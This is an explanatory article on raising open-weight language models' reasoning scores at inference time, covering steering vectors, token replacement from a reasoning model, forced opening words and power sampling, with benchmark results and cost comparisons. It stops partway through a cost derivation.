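# Improving open-weight models' reasoning at inference time: methods, access for smaller organisations, and safety

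## What can be changed in a model without retraining it

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Training is very expensive, but anyone who has the weights can change how the model answers without altering them. They can change the prompt, the numbers the model computes as it runs, or the way it picks its words. Such a change is called an inference-time intervention, where "inference" means running a trained model.

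Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested one such intervention in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Their October 2025 preprint reported that a model without reasoning training recovered up to 91% of the advantage of a reasoning-trained counterpart, with no weight updates. They revised the figure in the 2026 version, which gives averages of roughly 76% for one kind of reasoning model and 11% for another. If results like these hold up in practice, a capability that one laboratory paid to train could become cheap for others to add.

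### From text to the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here, then processes these lists, with each layer starting from the previous layer's output. The lists passed between layers are called activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

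Logits can be any size, so a further step turns them into probabilities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of inference-time methods, gives the probability of a token as exp(s)/Z, where s is the token's logit and Z is the sum of exp(s) over the whole vocabulary. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the second logit raises that token's probability to about 71% and lowers the other two.

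The program running the model then picks a token. It can always pick the likeliest one (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the original three tokens have probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, so sampling picks the likeliest token more often. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so changing a single word near the start can change the rest of a long solution.

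### Four places to intervene

The easiest thing to change is the text the model reads. A user can ask the model to work step by step or show it a few solved examples. Someone running the model on their own machine can also insert words into its answer, for instance by writing the opening sentence or by adding "Wait" where the model was about to stop. The model then continues as if it had written those words itself.

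The activations take more skill to change. The usual tool is a steering vector, a list of numbers that the operator adds to a layer's output to make some behaviour more likely. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built theirs by subtraction. They collected 500 chains of reasoning, had another model label the stretches where the writer backtracked or voiced uncertainty, averaged the activations over those stretches, and took away the average over the whole collection:

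u = mean activation where the behaviour occurs − mean activation overall

Adding the vector u, scaled to the typical size of an activation, to one middle layer made backtracking more frequent on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made backtracking rarer. This is good evidence that the operator can make a reasoning habit more or less frequent. It is weaker evidence about capability, because the experiment measured how often the habit appeared, and the steered models had already had reasoning training.

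An operator can also edit the logits without changing the layers, as in the three-token example above. The numbers added to the logits can be fixed in advance or computed at each step by a second model.

The operator can also generate many complete answers and keep the most common one or the one that a checking program rates highest. Welleck and colleagues group such procedures under "meta-generation" and note that they often need only black-box access (text in, text out), whereas token-by-token methods generally assume access to the model's logits or probabilities.

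### What an ordinary API allows

Most people reach the strongest models through an API, a paid connection that carries text to a model on the company's machines. An API permits some of the same changes. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer can write any prompt, request up to 128 answers to it (and pay for the tokens in all of them), set the temperature between 0 and 2, and add a bias of −100 to 100 to the logit of any token. The API can also return the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

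These settings let a user change the prompt, choose among answers and adjust a small part of the logits. A logit bias applies to a whole request, so a method that recomputes the logits at each step would need a new request for every token. It would also have only 20 candidate tokens to work with at each step, out of a vocabulary of typically tens of thousands or more. None of the settings gives direct access to the activations.

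Recent hosted models let customers change even less. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings whenever reasoning is switched on, and reasoning cannot be switched off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn in the entry for 7 October that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if they set the temperature or supply the opening of the model's answer. Customers of these models still control the prompt and can ask the same question many times. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can make changes in all four places, and no provider can remove that ability with an update.

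### Base models and reasoning models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a maths problem, it may solve it or write more problems like it, since textbooks contain both continuations. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. A reasoning model, which some papers call a "thinking model", has had different training that leads it to write a long chain of working before it answers. In the 2025 steering study's comparison on 100 tasks, five reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, against 14.4 for five models without that training, and more of their sentences backtracked or expressed doubt.

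Developers use two main methods to train models to reason. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text that led to correct answers. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, were trained this way from Qwen2.5 base models. Distillation trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its 671-billion-parameter R1 into models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters built on the open Qwen and Llama families. Developers can also combine the two methods. QwQ-32B was trained first on demonstrations and then with RL.

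How a model was trained to reason affects what an intervention could recover. RL rewards text that the model itself produced, so it can only strengthen a skill the model already shows at least occasionally. A distilled model may have learned habits its base never had. Venhoff and colleagues use this difference to explain their results of 76% for RL-trained models and 11% for distilled ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could instead reflect the limits of their method for finding vectors.

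### Scores, attempts and gap recovered

The scores in this literature come mostly from mathematics, where a program can check the answer:

- GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition mathematics.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder contest for secondary-school students, with 15 problems to a paper and a whole number as each answer.

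The first two benchmarks leave little room for improvement, since the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models in the 2026 experiment scored about 97% on both. AIME leaves more room, but its two papers each year contain only 30 problems in total, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. A gain on any of the three is weak evidence of better performance in law, medicine or laboratory work.

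Researchers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That success is only useful to someone who can tell it apart from the failures, which is trivial with an answer key but can be the hardest part of the task without one. Pass@k therefore measures what a model is able to solve and overstates what a user will get.

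To compare a modified model with a reasoning model, several researchers report the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (modified score − base score) / (reasoning score − base score)

If the base model scores 40, the modified model 55 and the reasoning model 60, the modification has gained 15 of the 20 available points, or 75% of the gap. This measure is useful because it puts models of different sizes on one scale, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. A two-point rise from 88 to 90 recovers 80% of the gap if the reasoning model scores 90.5, and so does a 40-point rise from 20 to 60 if the reasoning model scores 70.

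In the 2026 experiment, two models recovered similar shares of the gap to their reasoning counterparts but ended with very different scores. A half-billion-parameter model rose from 27.3 to 36.2 on MATH500, where its reasoning counterpart scored 36.6. It recovered 95% of the gap but still failed nearly two problems in three. A 32-billion-parameter model rose from 69.5 to 95.5 on GSM8K and recovered 94%. The percentage can also exceed 100, when the modified model beats the reasoning model, or fall below zero, when the change makes the model worse. Both happened in the experiment.

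A base model's score can also understate its reasoning ability. In these tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored about 69 on GSM8K, below the 14-billion-parameter version's 77. It seems unlikely that the larger model is worse at primary-school arithmetic. More probably, it lost marks by rambling or by giving its answer in a form the grader could not use. An intervention that fixed only these problems would still appear to recover reasoning.

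### Who pays, and when

Costs fall into two parts. The preparation cost is what someone spends once to set a method up, for example on computing a set of vectors or training a checker. The per-query cost comes round again with every answer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, drew this distinction for a wide range of techniques, including some that do adjust the weights a little. A few of their estimates show how differently the two parts can fall:

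| Technique | Preparation, as a share of original training compute | Per query, as a multiple of an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step working | none | 10 |
| An agent that shares work among copies of the model | none | about 80 |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Training the model to use a calculator and search engine | about 0.1% | 1 |
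| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. However, they ran no experiments themselves and have little confidence in any single estimate. They also left out the cost of human labour, which may be a small team's largest expense. The survey predates downloadable reasoning models, so it compared the techniques with more training rather than with switching to such a model.

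Whether preparation or per-query compute matters more depends on how many answers a person needs. For example, one method might need no preparation but use as much compute per query as ten ordinary answers, while another might use as much as 100,000 ordinary answers in preparation and nothing extra per query. The first uses less compute in total up to about 11,000 queries, so a public body that answers a million enquiries a year would want the second. Someone who needs a dozen good answers, whether for a research paper or for an attack, can accept a level of per-query compute that would make a commercial service unviable. Preparation can also drop to almost nothing if somebody else has already published the prepared files.

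This arithmetic matters for smaller actors, meaning anyone who can run an open-weight model but cannot pay for training at the frontier. They include university groups, start-ups, non-profits and public bodies, and also individuals or groups who mean harm. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. They put the compute for fine-tuning an existing model at typically under 1% of the original training cost and sometimes under 0.01%, which is less than $5,000 for a model that cost $50 million to train. They conclude that a much wider range of actors could extend the capabilities of advanced models, including for dangerous uses, than could train one.

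A method makes a difference to these people only if it works on problems other than those its inventors tuned it on, needs little compute and memory, and gives them something they could not already have. The compute and memory include what is needed for preparation, every later query and any second model. A method can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third. For instance, if it needs a reasoning model running alongside the base model, its user could simply put the question to the reasoning model. And if a good distilled model of the same size is free to download, a method that recovers three-quarters of that model's advantage is of interest mainly to scientists.

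## Steering a base model with a reasoning model's cues

Venhoff and colleagues built a hybrid model to find out what reasoning training teaches. A base model writes the whole answer, while a reasoning model processes the same text and determines when to steer the base model and in which direction. If a few well-timed interventions let the base model solve nearly as many problems as its reasoning counterpart, it could presumably already carry out the individual steps, such as setting up an equation or checking a sum, and training mostly taught it when to take them. If steering helps little, training may have added steps that the base model could not produce.

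### How the hybrid model works

The preparation starts from the reasoning model's own writing. Venhoff and colleagues collected its answers to 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam that ranges from law to physics. They split the answers into 430,122 sentences and averaged the activations over each one. They then grouped the sentences with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to squeeze its input through a bottleneck and rebuild it on the other side. For a sentence with average activation x, the network computes

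z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The network learns W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z (here, k = 3) and sets the rest to zero. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x.

Researchers who study the insides of language models usually give z far more entries than x, so that the network can make thousands of fine distinctions. Venhoff and colleagues gave z only 5 to 50 entries, while x has 1,536 even in their smallest model. This forces the network to group sentences by broad type. The 2026 version of their paper uses 5 to 15 types per reasoning model. Another language model named each type based on examples. The types for QwQ-32B include "Stating Known Equations", "Presenting Conclusions" and "Planning Next Steps", and one type in a distilled Llama model includes sentences like "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?"

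The next job is to find a steering vector for each type. The 2025 steering study subtracted one average activation from another. Here the researchers searched for each vector by optimisation. They took the 8,192 sentences that belonged most strongly to a type, kept the 2,048 that the base model found least likely, and looked for the vector v that made the base model most likely to write them. In symbols, they minimised

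L(v) = −Σ log p_base(y_t | all preceding text, with b + v added to one layer)

where the sum runs over the tokens y_t of the target sentence. The extra vector b, which they call the bias vector, is the same for every type. They trained it beforehand on randomly chosen stretches of the reasoning model's answers, to capture whatever those answers have in common. The base model's weights stay fixed throughout, but the search still works by gradient descent, the method that trains the weights of a model in the first place. "No weight updates" therefore does not mean "no training".

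When the hybrid answers a question, the program repeats a short cycle for each token:

1. Both models process the text so far. Where they agree on the next token, the base model carries on unaided.
2. Where they disagree, the autoencoder converts the reasoning model's activations into a score for each type of sentence, and the highest score decides which vector to use.
3. The program adds that vector to the base model's activations, a little over a third of the way up its layers, and the base model computes its next token again.

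In the preprint, the program also tried each vector at several strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore determined the kind of step and which of the base model's candidate tokens to keep, as well as the timing.

### The results in 2025 and 2026

The October 2025 preprint covered five pairs of models. All scores are percentages.

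| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K: base / hybrid / reasoning | Gap recovered | MATH500: base / hybrid / reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-distilled 1.5B | 83.8 / 80.8 / 80.8 | 0% | 66.2 / 68.4 / 78.6 | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-distilled 8B | 37.8 / 63.4 / 83.4 | 56.1% | 27.8 / 29.6 / 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-distilled 14B | 90.8 / 93.0 / 94.2 | 64.7% | 58.6 / 75.4 / 86.4 | 60.4% |
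| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-distilled 32B | 92.6 / 94.4 / 94.8 | 81.8% | 59.4 / 74.6 / 86.0 | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 92.6 / 94.8 / 96.4 | 57.9% | 63.4 / 84.4 / 86.4 | 91% |

The MATH500 results for the three largest pairs are the best evidence for the method, with gains of 15 to 21 points. The GSM8K recovery percentages are much weaker evidence. For the distilled 32-billion-parameter pair, 81.8% is a gain of 1.8 points out of a possible 2.2, or nine more correct answers out of a possible eleven on 500 questions. The smallest base model, a maths specialist, beat its distilled counterpart on GSM8K, and steering lowered its score to the counterpart's. The formula gives 100% recovery for this drop, but Venhoff and colleagues sensibly report it as zero.

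The scores also appear noisy. Qwen2.5-32B has two base scores on MATH500, 59.4 and 63.4, both without steering and with the same prompt, so differences of a few points deserve little weight. The two smallest models gained on MATH500 only after a wide search over steering strengths. With a narrower search, both hybrids scored below their unsteered base models (22.4 against 27.8 for Llama).

The 2026 version, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers nine pairs: four with RL-trained reasoning models, four with distilled ones, and one with QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The averages of roughly 76% for RL-trained models and 11% for distilled ones come from these pairs. In the RL pairs, the program steered only 5 to 12% of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, which had recovered 56.1% on GSM8K in the preprint, had a recovery near or below zero in this version.

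The authors also changed their explanation. In the preprint they suggested that distillation, like RL, might mainly teach a model when to use strategies it already has, but in the 2026 version they conclude that it teaches new ones. There was little sign of this in the preprint, where the eight results for distilled models average about 43%. The preprint's headline figure of 91% came from QwQ-32B on MATH500, which recovered only 14.3% in the later version. The prompt, the set of models and parts of the method all changed between the versions, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most.

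Venhoff and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence for the difference between RL and distillation. When they trained the steering vectors, the loss L(v) fell much lower for types of sentence from purely RL-trained models than for those from distilled models. This means that adding one vector was enough to make the base model likely to write an RL-trained model's sentences, but not a distilled model's.

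Some of this difference might appear without any vectors. RL trains a model on its own answers, so its sentences should stay close to what the base model would write, and a lower loss may partly reflect that closeness. The comparison also covers only one family of RL-trained models (Open-Reasoner-Zero) and one of distilled models (those made from R1), which differ in more than the type of training. The authors caution that they tested only mathematics. The finding for RL-trained models is fairly well supported, but the claim that distillation adds new skills rests mainly on a method failing, possibly because its vectors were weak.

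### How much of the gap is a matter of format

Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K in the preprint and about 69.5% in the 2026 version, with the same weights but different prompts. The preprint's prompt told the base model to answer the question and explain its reasoning step by step. The 2026 prompt added only the labels "Q:" and "A:" around the question. The 2026 version set a budget of 2,048 tokens and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers.

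The difference in base scores matters because it changes the size of the gap. In the 2026 version, the hybrid's 26-point rise recovered 94% of the gap, so the full gap was about 28 points. The preprint's base score was 23 points higher than the 2026 version's. On this rough comparison, asking the base model to work step by step closes about four-fifths of the later gap. The grader and the token limit may account for part of the 23 points. A clean test would run the base model with both prompts and keep everything else fixed.

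The researchers gave the base model and the hybrid the same prompt, but this does not remove the problem, because steering can supply working habits that a bare prompt leaves out. That effect is still informative about the model, and it fits the idea that RL teaches a model when to use skills it already has. But someone who wants correct answers can write a better prompt for free, so the fair baseline for them is a well-prompted base model.

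The token limit could also have affected the comparison between RL and distillation. In the preprint, the hybrid built from the distilled 14-billion-parameter pair averaged about 1,640 tokens per answer on GSM8K and 1,450 on MATH500, so a limit of 2,048 would probably cut off many of its answers. The hybrid guided by QwQ-32B averaged about 300 tokens on GSM8K and 920 on MATH500.

The preprint's MATH500 result is harder to put down to prompting, because the base model already had the step-by-step instruction and the hybrid still gained 21 points. To see where those points came from, Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time:

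| Version of the Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B hybrid | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4 |
| Bias vector only | 76.8 |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2 |
| Bias vector and trained vectors, chosen at random | 77.8 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 |

The bias vector alone produced 13.4 of the 21 points. According to a language model's comparison of 500 pairs of answers, it changed the style from terse numbered lists to fuller explanations that restated the problem and checked intermediate results. Applying the right vectors at the right moments added the other 7.6 points, about a third of the gap between the base model and QwQ-32B. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the three middle rows are effectively tied, but the full hybrid's lead over them is probably real.

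Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors hold too little information to spell out the answers to hundreds of problems. That is true, but the reasoning model also made choices as the answer unfolded. On MATH500 the program steered about 98 tokens per problem in this pair, each with a choice of ten vectors and six strengths, which leaves plenty of room for the reasoning model to influence the result. Random vectors added almost nothing, which is some evidence against this worry, but they had a length of one and may have been too weak to change many tokens.

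### Borrowing the reasoning model's tokens

A more direct experiment copies the reasoning model's tokens instead of using vectors. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained their own RL version of Qwen3-4B-Base and compared the two models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training set. Each model wrote 16 answers per problem, of up to 8,192 tokens each. RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

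Their replacement rule compares the likeliest next token according to each model. If b is the base model's likeliest token and r is the RL model's, then

- when b and r differ, the program writes r;
- when they match, it samples the next token from the base model's probabilities.

The two models' preferred tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per answer. Using the reasoning model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's score to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH500, the same method recovered 106.6% of the gain for this pair, 88.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair and 86.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama pair.

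Answer format explains less of the gain here than in the steering experiment. About 12% of the base model's AIME responses contained no final answer. If those had been right as often as the others, the base score would have risen by about 1.4 points, a small part of the 9.3-point gain.

One problem from 2025 shows how a single token can matter. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, twice by answering 118, the sum of the two families. In one answer under the replacement rule, the text had also reached 118, and the base model's most likely next token would have opened a new section. The RL model's most likely token, "Wait", replaced it. The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap, found that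 (0, 0) belongs to both families, and gave the correct answer of 117.

Zhang and colleagues examined the borrowed tokens in 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the replacements swapped one ordinary word for another, and only 2.6% involved openings, pause words such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re". A borrowed "Wait" doesn't always help. In one geometry problem, it prompted a valid doubt about whether a rhombus's diagonals must lie along the axes, but the rest of the answer still relied on that assumption and was wrong.

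Other researchers have found the same sparse pattern. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found that RL changed the preferred token at 1.0 to 4.1% of positions, nearly always to one already among the base model's top five. The base model's predictions were much less certain at those positions than elsewhere. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also have a reasoning model take over at selected tokens. They locate disagreements between the two models with measures such as −Σ p_base(w) log p_reasoning(w), summed over the vocabulary, which is large when the base model gives high probability to tokens that the reasoning model rates as unlikely.

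These results support the view that RL mostly redirects abilities a base model already has, but they complicate the idea that it teaches the model when to use them. Zhang and colleagues could use the base model's own uncertainty to predict where the two models would differ most. Their predictor ranked a high-difference position above an ordinary one about 97 to 98% of the time. But the base model needed the right token as well as the right position. When they inserted the base model's preferred token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, the score reached only 14.74%.

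All three of Zhang and colleagues' pairs used RL, but the replacement test could also help settle whether distillation adds new skills. If borrowing a few tokens from a distilled model worked as well as it did with the RL models, the 11% recovery in the steering experiment would look like a weakness of the vectors. If it took many more tokens, the case for new skills would be stronger.

### One opening word

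All 1,920 answers under the replacement rule began with "Alright", because the RL model almost always opens that way. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried forcing the base model to start with "Alright" and then letting it write the rest without intervention.

| Change to the base model | AIME pass@1 | Share of RL gain | RL model needed for each answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 0% | No |
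| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% | No |
| Begin with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% | No |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's favourite token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% | Yes, to find the disagreements |
| Use the RL model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% | Yes |

The opening word alone recovered about a third of the gain. The size of this effect is uncertain because the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and because adding ", I" to the opening halved the improvement. The later replacements contributed more, adding 5.2 points beyond the opening word (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6).

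Part of the effect may again come from format. When "Alright" replaced the opening token, that token was "Assistant" in 43% of cases, which suggests the base model was often about to continue the chat template instead of answering the question. Almost any sensible opening might have helped with that.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that a base model tends to give a short answer if it starts with "Answer", but deliberates and performs about as well as an RL-trained model if it starts with "Okay". They traced this difference to associations in the training text and tested the explanation by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in the data for a late stage of training. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then also set off reasoning.

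This helps explain the phrase "base models know how to reason". At least some base models were trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, and an opening word can prompt them to write in that style. How well this works should then depend on the training data, so a word that helps one model may do nothing for another. It should also depend on the difficulty of the problems. Wang and colleagues report scores close to RL's on MATH500, whereas Zhang and colleagues' single word recovered only about a third of the gain on AIME.

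### Forcing the model to "Wait"

People were inserting words into models' reasoning well before these experiments. The best-known method is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). When a model is about to end its reasoning, the program adds "Wait" to make it continue. To shorten the reasoning, the program can end it early and ask for the answer. The s1 model had already learned from examples of long reasoning, so "Wait" prompted behaviour it had picked up in training. Evidence on the value of such words is mixed. Zhang and colleagues point to later work by Chenlong Wang and colleagues (2025), who suppressed these words in reasoning models and got shorter answers with no loss of accuracy.

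The RL model in the AIME experiment wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, against 0.3 for the base model. It would be convenient if inserting more of them were enough. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed rules, and every rule that forced a reflective word made the base model worse:

- Forcing "Wait" where the base model was about to start a new section after a formula cut pass@1 from 10.00% to 4.48%.
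- Forcing the prefix "Re" (as in "Re-examining") by a similar rule gave 4.32%, and combining both rules gave 2.29%.
- Forcing "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five likeliest tokens gave 6.25%. All 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong.

A gentler rule, which raised the logit of "Re" by 2 or 4, produced scores of about 8.5%, within the normal variation between runs.

Hard problems might receive more insertions, which would make "Wait" look more harmful than it is. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by looking only at the 36 problems that the base model could solve. On these problems, answers were right 26.8% of the time with no insertion and 2.0% of the time with at least one. A fixed rule interrupts good reasoning as readily as bad, while the RL model's "Wait" depends on the claim just before it. These tests cover only one 4-billion-parameter model and simple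 rules, so a learned rule for when to insert "Wait" might still work. They do not show that budget forcing fails on models trained to reason.

### What someone needs to run these methods

The hybrid model and the token replacement both need the reasoning model for every answer, so anyone using them must keep two models in memory. Running the reasoning model alone would give a similar or better score. For Qwen3-4B on AIME, the reasoning model scored 19.32% alone, compared with 18.44% for the two models together. Zhang and colleagues' replacement runs took about a minute of GPU time per AIME answer on Nvidia H800 chips, and they present the method as a diagnostic, not a practical way to generate text. Venhoff and colleagues tried fewer steering strengths on their 32-billion-parameter model because of the cost.

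Token replacement solved more of the AIME problems at least once than the RL model did, but only when its extra computing was ignored. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5%, against 61.4% for the RL model, because its answers were more varied. But each attempt runs two models of the same size, so 128 attempts take roughly as many model runs as 256 from the RL model alone. With 128 attempts, token replacement solved 61.0%. With the 8-billion-parameter pair, it solved 64.2% in 128 attempts, against 66.8% for the RL model in 256.

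The bias vector may be more practical because it is the same for every question, and other researchers have developed vectors that need no second model once prepared. Of the methods here, only the forced opening word takes almost no extra work or compute. Once someone has found the word, anyone with the weights can add it in one line of code, and an answer takes more compute only if it runs longer. With the word added, the base model scores a modest 13.23% on AIME, compared with 19.32% for the RL version, so this method is most useful for a base model that has no reasoning version to download.

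## Power sampling: drawing better answers from the base model alone

Unlike steering and token replacement, power sampling needs only the base model. It uses the probabilities the model gives to its own text and requires no training, example problems or program to check answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced the method and reported MATH500 scores close to those of an RL-trained version of the same model.

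Power sampling comes from some researchers' theory that RL mostly "sharpens" a model, making answers that were already probable more probable. If they are right, sampling could favour probable answers directly, without the training.

### Sharpening whole answers

A model's probability for a whole answer x is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. The power distribution raises this product to a power α, which is greater than 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

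π(x) = p(x)^α / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y)^α over every possible answer y. Karan and Du mostly use α = 4. An answer that was twice as probable as another then becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α looks like the same operation, since it raises each token's probability to the power α. The difference is in the rescaling. Low temperature rescales at every token, while the power distribution rescales once, over complete answers. Karan and Du show why this matters with a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and answers two tokens long. The model gives ab a probability of 0.40, ba and bb 0.25 each, and aa zero. (These add up to 0.90, but only the ratios matter here.) With α = 2, the weights for the first token are:

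- under the power distribution, 0.40² = 0.160 for a, and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for b;
- at low temperature, 0.40² = 0.160 for a, and (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.250 for b.

Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of the continuations before squaring, which favours b because it has two continuations of middling probability. After rescaling, the base model writes ab, the single most probable answer, 44% of the time. The power distribution raises this to 56%, while low temperature reduces it to 39%. A tempting first step in a proof might resemble b if it has many possible continuations and the model has little confidence in any of them.

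A probable answer is not necessarily correct, so power sampling has to be tested. The results differ between easy and hard problems.

### How the sampler works

Nobody can compute Z, because it covers every possible text. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which dates from the 1950s. It only ever compares two versions of an answer, so Z cancels out. In their main experiments the program works like this:

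1. The model extends its answer by a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α, or 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the answer so far.
3. The model rewrites everything from that position to the end of the current block, at the same temperature.
4. The program keeps the new version with probability A and otherwise goes back to the old one.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program moves on to the next block, until the model ends its answer or reaches 3,072 tokens.

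The acceptance probability is

A = min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)])

where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. The q terms are there because the rewriting step produces some texts more often than others, and without them those texts would have an unfair advantage.

Because the rewriting uses temperature 1/α, the fraction is the product of a factor c for each rewritten token in the new text, divided by the same product for the old text. Each c is the sum of p(v)^α over every token v that could have come next at that point. It is close to 1 where the model gives one token nearly all the probability, and close to 0 where it spreads the probability over many tokens. In the two-token example, c for the second token is 1 after a and 0.5 after b, so a proposal to change ba into ab always succeeds, while a proposal to change ab into ba succeeds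 half the time. Over many rounds this undoes the low-temperature preference for b. In a long answer, the program tends to keep rewrites in which the model gives one token most of the probability at each step.

### Most of the gain comes from low temperature

Karan and Du tested two base models and one small instruction-tuned model, Phi-3.5-mini. They compared each with a version trained by RL on problems from the MATH training set. Besides MATH500, they used HumanEval (164 short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). All scores are percentages for a single final answer, and the "base" column shows results at a temperature of 1.

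| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
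| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its RL-trained version, but low temperature alone recovered 67%. Of the 25.2 points gained, 19.4 came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, and 5.8 came from the sampler. The split for this model is similar on HumanEval and GPQA, where low temperature supplied about 75% and 68% of the gain. At a temperature of 1, the model regularly samples unlikely tokens, and one bad token can ruin a solution hundreds of tokens long. Few people would use that setting for mathematics, so the low-temperature score is the fairer baseline.

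Power sampling's wins over RL on HumanEval also need careful interpretation, because the RL models had trained only on mathematics and the coding test measures how well that training transfers. For Phi-3.5-mini, RL hardly changed the MATH500 score and lowered the HumanEval score, so power sampling's lead of nearly 60 points mostly reflects an unsuccessful training run. Answer format may matter too. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.0% on HumanEval for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B, almost twice the 32.9% that Karan and Du measured for the same model at the same temperature. The prompt or the grading must have differed, and the gap is larger than anything the sampler added.

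Power sampling seems to preserve variety better than RL. When Azizi and colleagues allowed 16 attempts at each MATH500 problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling solved about 98% of the problems at least once, while the RL model levelled off near 90%. Karan and Du found that the base model catches up with power sampling given enough attempts. Power sampling therefore needs fewer attempts to find solutions the base model could already produce, and there is no sign that it finds new ones.

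### What each answer costs

The method has no preparation cost, but every answer is expensive. Suppose an answer has T tokens in blocks of B, with N rewrites per block. When the program reaches block k, the text is kB tokens long and a random position falls halfway along it on average, so each rewrite generates about kB/2 tokens. Adding this up over all T/B blocks gives roughly

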